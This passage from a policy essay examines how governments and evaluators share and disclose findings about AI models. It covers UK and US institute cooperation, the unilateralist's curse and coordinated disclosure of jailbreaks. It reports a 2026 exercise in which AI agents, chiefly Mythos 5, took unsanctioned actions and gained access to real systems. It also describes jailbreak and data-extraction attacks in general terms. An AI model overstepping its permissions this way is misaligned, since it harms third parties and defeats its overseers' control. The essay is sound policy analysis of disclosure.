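| Send it to Japan's institute | Needs American consent | Britain decides |
| Tell the maker of the component | Needs American consent | Britain decides |
| Publish the score | Needs American consent | Britain decides, subject to the developer's terms |
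| Reveal that CAISI found the same thing | Needs American consent | Still needs American consent |

The developer's terms matter because UK AISI may have tested a version of Larch that ordinary customers can't get. British officials might also classify the result themselves, or delay its release as a courtesy to the US government.

A dispute would arise if the Americans doubted that the second discovery was independent. The four people who read CAISI's report learned which component had the flaw, and that two weeks of better prompting had raised Larch's score from 6 to 22. If one of those readers helped to plan the British test, or just mentioned to a colleague that file-transfer software was worth testing, the result would come partly from American information. CAISI could then reasonably demand a say in its release.

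Two closely matching reports on an AI model are weaker evidence of copying than two closely matching reports from spies, because both teams tested the same model, perhaps with the same software. UK AISI could protect itself against a charge of copying by keeping dated test plans and logs, and by keeping allied reports away from the people who test the model. Software companies use a similar separation, called a clean room, when they write their own version of a competitor's product. This separation is difficult for a small institute, where the specialists who would learn most from CAISI's report are probably the ones who should run the test.

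Judges sometimes decide whether an ally's information stays secret. In 2010 the English Court of Appeal considered whether to publish seven paragraphs summarising American intelligence about the treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a former Guantánamo detainee. The Foreign Secretary argued that publication would breach originator control and that the United States might share less in future. The judges took the principle seriously but ordered publication, largely because an American court had already made public findings about the same treatment. By the same reasoning, Britain would find it harder to justify keeping CAISI's report on Larch secret after someone else had published the result.

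### What the two institutes have agreed

The arrangements between the institutes are much looser than the intelligence agreements. On April 1, 2024, the American commerce secretary and the British technology secretary signed a memorandum of understanding under which the institutes would share information about models' capabilities and risks, carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, and look into exchanging staff. Such a memorandum is not a treaty, so either side can stop cooperating without breaking any law.

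In their first joint tests, the institutes went further than they had promised in the memorandum by testing models that were not yet public. They published results for an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and for OpenAI's o1 in December. Each institute ran its own tests, and they put the results in a single report.

The governments renewed the partnership in September 2025 as part of a wider technology deal. Washington reportedly suspended that deal in December over trade disagreements, but the institutes kept working together and jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026. Neither government is known to have published rules for how an institute should handle a result it holds when the other country has classified that result.

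### What Britain publishes about American models

UK AISI has published the kind of finding about American models that the NSA would now classify if it came from the agency's own benchmarks. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reported a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking tasks that no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control systems.

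The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed on April 30. On expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Earlier that month, UK AISI had given Mythos Preview 73%. The tasks or the number of attempts may have changed. Since Mythos Preview's own score differed by more than four points between the two reports, GPT-5.5's lead of under three points means little. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports UK AISI's view that cyber abilities increasingly emerge as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, so other developers are likely to reach them too.

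Without British help, a foreign state could have learned more about GPT-5.5 than about Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 was already on general sale (Willison, 2026), so any competent laboratory could have tested the public version. Mythos Preview was available only to organisations that Anthropic had approved. If UK AISI had said nothing about it, the public would have had to rely mainly on Anthropic's own account.

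In May, UK AISI published new results for Mythos Preview in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* after receiving a newer checkpoint, a later version of the same model. The newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. An ally that had received only the April results, in confidence, would have been wrong about what the model could do within about a month. A shared finding needs a version number and a date, and somebody has to keep it current.

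The same post disclosed an internal estimate from February. UK AISI had estimated that the length of hacking task leading models could complete 80% of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, or growing nearly sixfold per year. Its November 2025 estimate had been a doubling every eight months, or slightly less than threefold growth per year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. UK AISI does, then, withhold some findings for a while, and this one would have been useful to allied governments in February.

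### Who disclosed the July incident

UK AISI's most awkward publication about American models is *Incident Report*, which covers a hacking exercise the institute ran in late July 2026. During the exercise, AI agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. The institute's security monitoring raised an alert on July 28, and the institute published the report a week later.

| Date in 2026 | Who disclosed it | What they disclosed |
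|---|---|---|
| July 30 | Anthropic | Three separate incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems |
| August 4 | UK AISI | The July incident, with the models' names, the settings and a technical report |
| August 31 | Anthropic | That it was analysing its own incidents and the British one in depth |
| October 23 | UK AISI | An investigation of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did |
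| October 23 | Anthropic | Its own analysis of the same behaviour |

The August report attributed 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions to Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. UK AISI also published its own mistakes. It had left internet access open, lacked monitoring designed to watch the agents live, and misconfigured some tasks so that they looked impossible to solve as intended. Because of these conditions, the rates are a poor guide to how either model behaves in ordinary use.

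Before publishing its post, UK AISI informed GitHub, the American code-hosting company whose site the agents had used, and contacted others affected. It also planned an outside review by METR. The post does not mention any contact with an American government agency, although UK AISI may have informed one privately.

Anthropic's dates come from *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In October, Anthropic and UK AISI published separate investigations on the same day. For UK AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues ran simulated copies of the exercise and found similar problems in other companies' models, as reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined the original transcripts. Readers could compare the developer's explanation with a foreign government's, which they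 could not have done if either had treated the July records as secret.

### Controlling an ally's discoveries

Four weeks after the first British report, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) notes that Anthropic gave no reason and did not connect the decision with the July findings, though the timing invites suspicion.

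Another explanation emerged later in September. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relays a Politico report that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. An American official told Politico that Washington wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. But UK AISI had tested OpenAI's Astra in early September, around the time of its release, which is consistent with the American official's account only if American testers had finished with Astra first.

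On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had already reversed the request after lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (Butcher, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, 2026). The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the reversal (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026).

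Withholding a model from British scientists prevents them from discovering anything in it for themselves, which originator control cannot do. The question of who owns such a discovery therefore doesn't arise. Britain also has little recourse, because UK AISI cannot compel companies to share their models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out this limit.

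The advantage shrinks once a model goes on general sale. Kelly lists Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna among the models the companies launched on September 22, while the request was apparently in force.

### Allies outside the Five Eyes

Only four of the Network's ten members belong to the Five Eyes: the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The other six, including Japan and the European Union, help write its guidance and take part in its joint exercises, but there is no public evidence that they receive classified findings about models through the Network.

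Some of the six could receive unpublished findings by other routes. Japan and the European Union each signed an agreement with the United States in 2007 on protecting classified information. Such agreements set out how to protect a secret after one government has decided to share it, but they don't oblige anyone to share.

Originator control could put Britain, which coordinates the Network, in an uncomfortable position. If Japan's institute gave Larch a score that was far too low, UK AISI might know from CAISI's report that the score was wrong but be unable to say so. Unlike with GLM-5.3, the Japanese testers would have no published scores to warn them. British scientists could run their own test and send Japan the result, as long as they could show that they had not used the American report.

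For now, the six members outside the Five Eyes seem to receive mostly public information. After the July incident, UK AISI referred organisations to guidance from the NCSC and to a joint call for action by the heads of the Five Eyes' cyber security agencies. Organisations outside the Five Eyes can follow this advice just as easily, but it covers updates and access controls and would not help an institute check its measurement of a particular model.

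### A channel between rivals

The United States and China have no comparable arrangement for sharing secrets, and neither would trust the other with a working jailbreak. But in May 2026 China's foreign ministry confirmed that Trump and Xi had agreed on an intergovernmental dialogue about AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), MacCarthy and Schonander advised limiting the dialogue to a modest exchange of technical practices on shared dangers such as hacking and weapons misuse. They also recommended leaving export controls and access to American models off the agenda, and sending technical experts along with the senior officials.

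Chen reported that by early September the Americans wanted to discuss monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI. The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports* described the realistic outcome as a channel, "somewhere to report an incident and be believed". After the summit later that month, the United States announced a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents.

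Little is public about how the channel will work, but governments need not share much through it. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. They could do this without revealing how their weapons worked. Similarly, Washington could tell Beijing that an American company's agent had escaped from a test and was attacking Chinese servers, and that nobody had ordered the attack. Chinese officials could start defending the servers without knowing the test questions or the prompts.

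Even a short warning would tell Beijing that an American agent was capable of the attack, and Beijing might not believe that it was an accident. Each government therefore has a reason to report late, or to wait and see whether the other side notices. Neither government needed the channel to learn about the July incident, because UK AISI had already published the models' names, the settings and the number of runs.

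## Why do more independent testers make a harmful disclosure more likely?

UK AISI could publish its account of the July incident because it had discovered the facts itself. Most evaluators are free to publish what they discover, so a harmful finding stays private only if everyone who makes it decides to keep quiet. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why this is a weak safeguard even when everybody means well.

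Bostrom and colleagues imagine several people who can each carry out an act that affects everyone. Each wants to go ahead only if the act would do more good than harm, and each judges this separately, with some error. If the act is harmful, most of them will probably see that, but it takes only one person who overestimates its value for the act to happen. The more people there are, the more likely it is that somebody makes this mistake. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

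One of the paper's examples is the hydrogen bomb article in *The Progressive*. By the late 1970s, four governments are thought to have known how the bomb worked, and each had chosen to keep it secret. The magazine's staff decided that publication would do more good than harm. The paper leaves open whether they were right. It is more definite that Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner, did harm when he imported a dozen or two English rabbits in 1859. Many others could have done the same. The rabbits became the country's most reviled pest.

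### The most optimistic estimate decides

Suppose that N evaluators have made the same finding, and that V is the true net value of publishing it, which is negative if publication does more harm than good. Nobody knows V. Each evaluator forms an estimate, equal to V plus a random error, and publishes if the estimate is above zero. Let p be the probability that one evaluator mistakes a harmful publication for a beneficial one. That evaluator keeps quiet with probability 1 − p. If the errors are independent, all N keep quiet with probability (1 − p)^N, and the probability that at least one publishes is

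1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose ten institutes in different countries have each found the prompts that raised Larch's score in the invented test, and that publishing them would help attackers more than defenders. The institutes' errors in judging the value of publishing follow a normal distribution, and one unit of value is one standard deviation of those errors. If the true value, V, is −1, an institute publishes by mistake only when its error is greater than +1, so the probability that it publishes, p, is 0.159. The probability that at least one of the ten publishes is 1 − 0.841^10, or 0.82.

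| Evaluators with the finding | Probability that someone publishes | Estimated benefit each must demand to bring it back to 0.159 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.159 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 1.12 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 1.38 |

The last column comes from working the formula backwards. For all ten evaluators to keep quiet with probability 0.841, each must keep quiet with probability 0.983, the tenth root of 0.841. That leaves each a 1.7% chance of publishing, which is about how often an error exceeds 2.12 standard deviations. Since the true value is −1, each evaluator should publish only if it estimates a benefit of at least 1.12.

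The evaluators in this example are neither reckless nor selfish, and their estimates are right on average. As a group grows, its average estimate tends to get closer to the truth, but its highest estimate gets further from it. Among ten evaluators, the highest estimate is about 1.5 standard deviations too high on average, and whether the prompts become public depends on that estimate.

N includes only the evaluators who have made the finding, not everyone who tests the model. Several teams found R1's weak refusals within weeks, but perhaps only two laboratories would discover a rare biological capability, which would make the probability of publication 0.29. A secrecy law removes from N only the evaluators it binds. If one state silenced four of the ten institutes in the Larch example, the probability would fall from 0.82 to 0.65.

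### Pooling, caution and deference

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which says that people who can each act alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the effect of their numbers. They could do this by pooling their judgements, raising their own thresholds for acting or deferring to a group.

In the model, pooling estimates works best. If the ten institutes averaged their estimates and acted on the result, they would publish the Larch prompts by mistake less than 0.1% of the time. But the institutes cannot discuss a finding without revealing it. If an American institute consulted one in Shanghai about whether to publish a finding, it would disclose the finding unless the Shanghai institute had already made it.

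Rival states could more safely agree in advance on how to treat whole classes of findings. They already have places to meet, such as the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, which Singapore held for the second time in May 2026. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) names people from Fudan University, Huawei and Japan's AI Safety Institute. The previous year's document, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, counted some research on assessing dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest.

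Pooling is easier among organisations that already work together. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes how MLCommons, a benchmarking consortium, decided what to release about jailbreaks of eight open-weight models. MLCommons treated every disclosure as irreversible and judged each by the worst harm it could realistically cause. Before publishing, it sent preliminary results and a disclosure plan to members and outside experts. It withheld the attack prompts and each model's results on particular hazards. Child-safety experts, however, wanted each model's results on child sexual exploitation to be published, and MLCommons expects to include them in later releases, with margins of error.

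An evaluator can raise its own threshold for publishing without contacting a rival. Auction bidders face a similar problem, because the winner is often whoever most overestimated the prize's value. A sensible bidder therefore offers what the prize would be worth if everyone else had valued it lower. An evaluator can likewise ask what publication would be worth if its own estimate were the highest. In a version of the model where acts are as likely to be good as bad, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each agent should act only if it estimates a benefit of at least 0.54 when there are two agents, or at least 1 when there are four.

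To choose a threshold, however, an evaluator has to guess how many others have the finding, and some of them may be intelligence agencies that would never admit it. An evaluator who is alone but assumes that ten have the finding, and so sets a threshold of 1.12, will withhold a finding truly worth +1 about 55% of the time. Every evaluator also has to adopt the higher threshold. If only nine of the ten Larch institutes did, the probability of publication would be 0.28 instead of 0.159.

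*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a game-theory forum post, points out that the worst results depend on agents naively following their own impressions. An agent's decision matters only if nobody else publishes, and the others' silence suggests that they saw a danger. But if everyone reasons this way and keeps quiet, silence stops being informative. In one stable solution, agents with a favourable impression publish only some of the time. For 15 agents whose impressions are right 75% of the time, with equal stakes either way, they publish about one time in seven. A harmful paper then appears in about 43% of cases, compared with 99% if everyone follows their own impression and 2% if they pool their impressions in a majority vote.

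Deference lets evaluators keep their own opinions as long as they don't act on them alone. Even letting the tallest person decide would bring the probability back to 0.159, since only one person's error would count. More practically, evaluators could obey existing laws and institutions, hold a majority vote, or imagine how such a vote would go.

National institutions cannot solve the problem between countries. Bostrom and colleagues warn that deferring to national laws would recreate it, because the country that views an act most favourably is the most likely to permit it. In June, CNAS (2026) proposed that CAISI and the NSA run a standing process to reproduce newly reported jailbreaks, assess their severity and authorise public disclosure. That could restrain American researchers who submitted their findings, but a laboratory in Seoul could publish the same jailbreak without asking. A vote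 among states would require each state to abide by the result even if it lost. Bostrom and colleagues suggest there may be good reason to exclude a country that wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. Coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the developer first and they agree on a date, requires less trust between rivals.

### How real evaluators differ from the model

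Evaluators' errors are correlated because evaluators read the same papers, run the same public benchmarks and often use the same software. If half the variance in their errors came from these shared sources, the probability that at least one of ten would publish the Larch prompts would fall from 0.82 to about 0.54. But shared errors also weaken the remedies. If every institute underestimates how useful the prompts are to criminals, a vote will not correct the mistake.

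Evaluators also have different motives. Companies and governments may gain when a rival's model looks dangerous, and academics need publications. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) observe in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that universities seldom grant tenure for papers that researchers decided not to publish. If such interests inflated every estimate by half a standard deviation, p would rise to 0.31 and the probability for ten evaluators to about 0.975. Other motives, such as fear of prosecution or of losing a developer's cooperation, discourage publication. A hostile intelligence agency may see harm to foreign hospitals as a benefit, but it would rather use the finding secretly than publish it.

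The model assumes that an evaluator either publishes a finding or keeps quiet, but a real evaluator can release part of it. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) suggests reporting only that an AI model has passed a dangerous threshold, set high enough to conceal the details. But when several evaluators each release a part, outsiders may be able to assemble the whole. Lewis and colleagues compare such information to pieces of a puzzle. A piece is more dangerous when few others are missing, and the hardest piece to discover is the most dangerous.

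In the model, the harm occurs once, however many people publish. An evaluator who learns that the Larch prompts are already public can therefore expect to do little further damage by repeating them. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) makes a related argument about model weights. By releasing R1, DeepSeek shortened any lead an American laboratory could have gained by withholding a comparable model, though by different amounts for different kinds of user.

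A finding can be dangerous to publish even if other laboratories could make it. Lewis and colleagues say this depends on who the attackers are. If they are few and highly capable, they will probably discover an easy finding themselves, so defenders gain more from its publication. If there are many unskilled attackers, publishing even an easy finding can be risky, because most of them would never have discovered it on their own. A foreign intelligence service could find the flaw in Larch's file-transfer component without help, but the average ransomware gang might not.

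### The record in biology

In 2016 the virologist David Evans and a team at the University of Alberta made horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018), the American drug company Tonix funded the work to show that the synthesis was possible and eventually to produce a safer smallpox vaccine. Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether this was a case of the unilateralist's curse, in which one scientist in a hundred does something that should not be done.

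Experts disagreed about the value of the work, as the model would predict. Critics thought the researchers had removed obstacles for anyone who wanted to make smallpox, but DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall, in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus*, concluded that such experiments would remain technically difficult even after publication, which limited the number of people who could misuse them. Nobody can observe V, so it is hard to prove that Evans overestimated it. Koblentz (2020) titled an article *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose. Nobody seems to care*. The lack of attention fits the idea that later disclosures matter less, but people could equally have stopped paying attention to a growing danger.

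In an earlier case that Lewis and colleagues describe, Australian researchers reported in 2001 that a modified mousepox virus had killed vaccinated mice, which raised fears that someone could alter smallpox in a similar way. Stories then circulated about other researchers who had obtained surprising and potentially dangerous results, thrown out their virus stocks and published nothing. If the stories are true, the public learned of such work from the group that was least worried about publishing it. Some experts still thought the publication was beneficial, because it encouraged the development of drugs to back up the vaccine.

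Ten years later, two teams separately showed that H5N1 bird flu could become transmissible between mammals. Ron Fouchier led one in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who has laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, led the other. An American advisory board recommended against publishing the papers, the Dutch government tried to use export controls, and influenza researchers paused such work, but both papers came out in 2012. Those who wanted the details withheld had to deal with two teams, two journals and several governments.

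Biology gives evaluators a reason for caution, but it is an imperfect guide to AI. Someone who reads a paper on a virus still needs a laboratory and practical skills to cause harm, while someone who reads a jailbreak may only have to paste it into a model.

### When one actor can block a useful finding

The same mathematics applies in reverse when publication requires everyone's consent, because the party with the most pessimistic estimate then decides. Suppose that a finding is truly worth +1 and that three parties, such as a developer and two governments that tested the model together, can each veto it. If each wrongly objects with probability 0.159, the probability that at least one blocks the finding is 0.40. With ten parties it is 0.82, the same as the probability that at least one of ten evaluators publishes something harmful. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the veto in the United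 Nations Security Council.

Originator control gives an ally this kind of veto over any report it supplies. *The Heckler's Veto Is Also Subject to the Unilateralist's Curse*, a forum post, argues that if any one member of a review board can veto a publication, the board will suppress too much, however sensible its members are. A commenter replies that the reviewers could vote. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes something similar for safety research, where a committee would rule on hazardous information and a log would record every exception to disclosure.

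A single team can sometimes withhold a useful finding. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not seem to neutralise. They published their papers without the toxin's genetic sequence because they feared someone might use it to make a weapon. This limited how many laboratories could work on a treatment. It also kept an error from being found until other laboratories received samples of the bacteria. Lewis and colleagues report that these laboratories' tests contradicted the original findings on both the sequence and the antitoxins.

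Independent evaluators are the best protection against this kind of failure. If ten of them have a finding worth +1, the chance that all ten mistake it for a harmful one is about one in 100 million. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls a related effect the "flipside" of the curse. If one state works out how to keep advanced AI under control and shares the method, other states are likely to adopt it. A policy that reduces the number of independent evaluators makes both harmful and useful disclosures less likely.

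### Mistaken majorities

A norm of conformity can protect a majority that is wrong. Bostrom and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most officials with access to the documents would presumably have voted against releasing them. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas admit that the norm seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church. They also warn that conformity could help already powerful groups coordinate.

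They reply that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded better than those who did damage. Fear of authority may also have made people too cautious in the past, and the curse may have usefully offset that caution. If so, removing the curse while the fear remained could make things worse. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another forum post, argues that the fear does remain, since dissenters still risk lawsuits, prison and the loss of their careers. The post favors arguments about specific harms over a general rule of deference, and treats well-meaning people acting alone as at most a minor factor in the spread of weapons technology.

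Armstrong's reply to the 2016 paper, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), takes a position between these views. Markets, courts and regulators already catch many individual mistakes, so an optimistic drug researcher can safely send a promising molecule on for testing. The curse matters most where no such protection exists, and Armstrong names rare catastrophes, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. He expected future AI to combine all three. On this view, testers need special restraint in disclosing a jailbreak that helps users make a pathogen, but not one that produces rude jokes.

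If only officials cleared to see a classified test result may vote on its release, the voters are likely to share the outlook of the agency that classified it. Outsiders can't join the vote without learning the secret. The 2013 paper suggests that insiders imagine how outsiders would vote if they knew it, but the same officials would still be guessing what the public would want.

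## Can the rules for disclosing software flaws work for AI models?

For decades, security researchers have had to decide whether to publish findings that could help attackers. Most follow coordinated disclosure, in which the finder privately tells the maker about a flaw, allows time for a repair and then publishes. This works because the maker can usually repair the product, but it is less certain that an AI model can be repaired.

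### From private report to publication

The institute in the invented Larch test would first send the maker of the flawed file-transfer component a private report giving the affected version, the steps that trigger the flaw and the damage an attacker could do. The maker's engineers would repeat the steps to confirm the flaw, judge how serious it is, and write a patch. The maker, or another authorised organisation, would then give the flaw a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, so that security staff everywhere knew they were discussing the same problem. The maker would then release the patch with a public notice. The institute could publish its own account that day, or wait a few weeks while customers installed the patch.

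The finder normally sets a deadline, because some companies used to delay acting on reports. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, allows 90 days for the company to release a patch, plus 30 more for users to install it if it arrives on time. If attackers are already using the flaw, the company gets seven days. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University normally publishes after 45 days. A finder can extend these periods for a company that is making progress.

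When many companies' products share a flaw, a coordinator such as CERT/CC contacts them all and tries to get them to agree on one date for publishing it. Keeping the flaw secret until then is hard. In mid-2017 Google told chip makers about Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in most modern processors, and the companies planned to publish on January 9, 2018. Outsiders noticed unexplained changes to the Linux operating system, and the news came out six days early. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Intel had told some customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, before it told the US government.

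### Where AI flaws differ

Some flaws in AI products fit this procedure well. In January 2025 the security firm Aim Security told Microsoft that a malicious email could make its Copilot assistant leak a company's data. Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers, gave it a CVE number and disclosed it in June. Only Microsoft had to act, and it controlled every copy of the service.

A reported jailbreak can be hard to confirm because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. If a jailbreak works 10% of the time and the developer tries it ten times, there is a 35% chance (0.9^10) that every attempt fails, which could lead the developer to dismiss the report. The developer would need 29 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. The reporter and the developer may also disagree about whether the resulting answer is harmful enough to count as a flaw.

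The finder of a flaw may also not know whom to tell. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) found strings of characters that made small open models answer requests they would normally refuse, then tried the strings on commercial models. They worked up to about 88% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 but about 2% of the time on Anthropic's Claude 2. The finder therefore has to test each model, whereas someone who finds a flaw in a shared software component can often identify the affected programs from a list of products that contain it.

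Repair is the step in the disclosure process that works least well for AI models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word forever could make it recite passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on August 30, 2023, and published 90 days later. They noted that blocking the prompt does not fix the underlying problem, because the model has still memorised the data. Anthropic's remedy for the Amazon jailbreak was also a filter. A developer cannot add a filter to copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

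A CVE number normally identifies a defect in a particular product, so it doesn't easily fit a prompting technique that works to varying degrees on a dozen models. It fits a general capability even less well. If Larch can write exploits because it is good at programming, its developer has no defect to correct and can only restrict who uses the ability. The people who most need a warning are the makers and users of the software those exploits might target.

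Coordinated disclosure does apply to the flaws such a model finds, but it is harder to follow when there are so many. By May 22, Anthropic had formally reported 530 serious flaws that Claude Mythos found through Project Glasswing, and the software's maintainers had patched 75 of them, or 14%. *Policy Pulse* (2026), which reports these figures, is a bulletin from disclose.io, a group that promotes legal protection for security researchers. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. If a finder publishes after 90 days whether or not a flaw is patched, a volunteer with 40 reports from an AI model may not be able to fix every flaw before attackers learn of it.

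### One jailbreak, three countries

Suppose a researcher in Seoul finds a prompt that makes three invented models explain how to attack a water-treatment plant. Larch is American and closed-weight, Alder is French and closed-weight, and Plum is Chinese and open-weight. The researcher tells all three developers on the same day, so that none gets a head start, and asks CERT/CC to coordinate.

| Day | What happens | Who now knows |
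|---|---|---|
| 0 | The researcher sends the prompt and test logs | Three developers and CERT/CC |
| 2 | Plum's developer reports to China's industry ministry, if Chinese rules on software flaws apply | Chinese officials |
| 12 | Larch's developer adds a filter and tells CAISI | American officials |
| 25 | Plum's developer filters its own service, and CERT/CC alerts other companies that host Plum | Hosts in several countries |
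| 60 | Alder's developer adds a filter | Nobody new |
| 90 | The researcher publishes the models' names and advice for hosts, but not the prompt | Everyone, except for the prompt |

The researcher decides when to publish. Alder's developer can ask for more time, and a reasonable researcher would probably agree if the developer's filter was nearly ready. The US government could pressure Larch's developer or CERT/CC, which receives federal money, but neither the developer nor CERT/CC could stop the researcher from publishing. The South Korean government could try to stop publication under its own law. Any recipient can also publish early, and each additional recipient makes this more likely, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

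On day 90, thousands of private copies of Plum remain vulnerable, and waiting another 90 days would not change that. A warning helps their owners because it can prompt them to add a filter, but publishing the prompt itself would help attackers more than owners. The usual argument for releasing full technical details is that users can protect themselves by installing the patch, which does not apply to people who run Plum without a filter.

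CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, has already handled a similar case. In April 2025 it published a note on two jailbreaks that worked on services from American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as well as China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral. The note gave the case a CERT/CC number and described the techniques in general terms. DeepSeek replied that the problem was a traditional jailbreak, not an architectural vulnerability. Existing institutions can therefore pass a warning between rival countries, but they have no agreed test for whether the recipients have fixed the problem.

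### A system for reporting AI flaws

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes adapting the practices for disclosing software flaws to general-purpose AI. The first of its three main recommendations is a standard report, in which the finder records the system and version, how to reproduce the flaw, who it could harm and which of the developer's policies it breaks. A developer could then sort hundreds of reports, and two laboratories could tell whether they had found the same flaw.

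Second, they recommend that developers run disclosure programmes covering a broad range of flaws and protect people who test in good faith. Many companies' terms forbid attempts to bypass safeguards, so a tester who reports a jailbreak may be admitting to a breach of contract. The company could close the tester's account or sue. A safe harbour is a promise not to do either as long as the tester follows published rules, such as leaving other people's data alone.

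Finally, the paper calls for a shared coordination centre that would receive reports and pass them to every developer, host or other organisation a flaw might affect. This would address the problem of transfer, but the centre would also hold a collection of working jailbreaks that intelligence agencies and criminals would badly want to steal. It could reduce the danger by sending hosts a detection rule and withholding the prompt.

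By late 2026 the safe harbour had made the most progress. The bug-reporting company HackerOne introduced a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which developers can choose to adopt. According to *Policy Pulse*, it extends HackerOne's existing protections for security researchers to AI testing. Some developers also pay for jailbreaks. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that gets a model to answer a whole set of dangerous biology questions. OpenAI made participants sign nondisclosure agreements, which keep findings secret without the deadline that normally ends the secrecy of a private report.

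Developers have also begun sharing reports with each other. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, announced that they had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. No Chinese developer belongs to the forum, so a report of a jailbreak that also worked on Plum would have to reach Plum's developer some other way.

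EO 14409 told the US Treasury, the NSA and CISA to work with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to form a new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The text in the Federal Register covers scanning for these vulnerabilities, validating them and distributing patches, but does not mention jailbreaks or other flaws in the AI models themselves. *Policy Pulse* objected that the order also sets out no procedure for telling defenders what the models discover.

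The White House launched the clearinghouse on July 14 under the name Gold Eagle. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that Gold Eagle can coordinate repairs but not order companies to make them. The administration had not explained how it would protect the sensitive data it received. Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* reports that Gold Eagle was already taking in vulnerabilities when it launched. On July 15, CISA, the NSA and British, Dutch and Japanese cyber security bodies jointly issued guidance on good practice, so the allies at least share advice on software.

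Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government had promised too much, though they saw some use in helping organisations decide what to patch first. By September, companies could choose from several federal, state and private schemes (Wiley, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, 2026). Having more schemes gives people who find flaws more options, but makes it harder to work out where to send a report. No international centre for AI flaws like the one Longpre and colleagues wanted appears to have opened.

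### China's two-day rule

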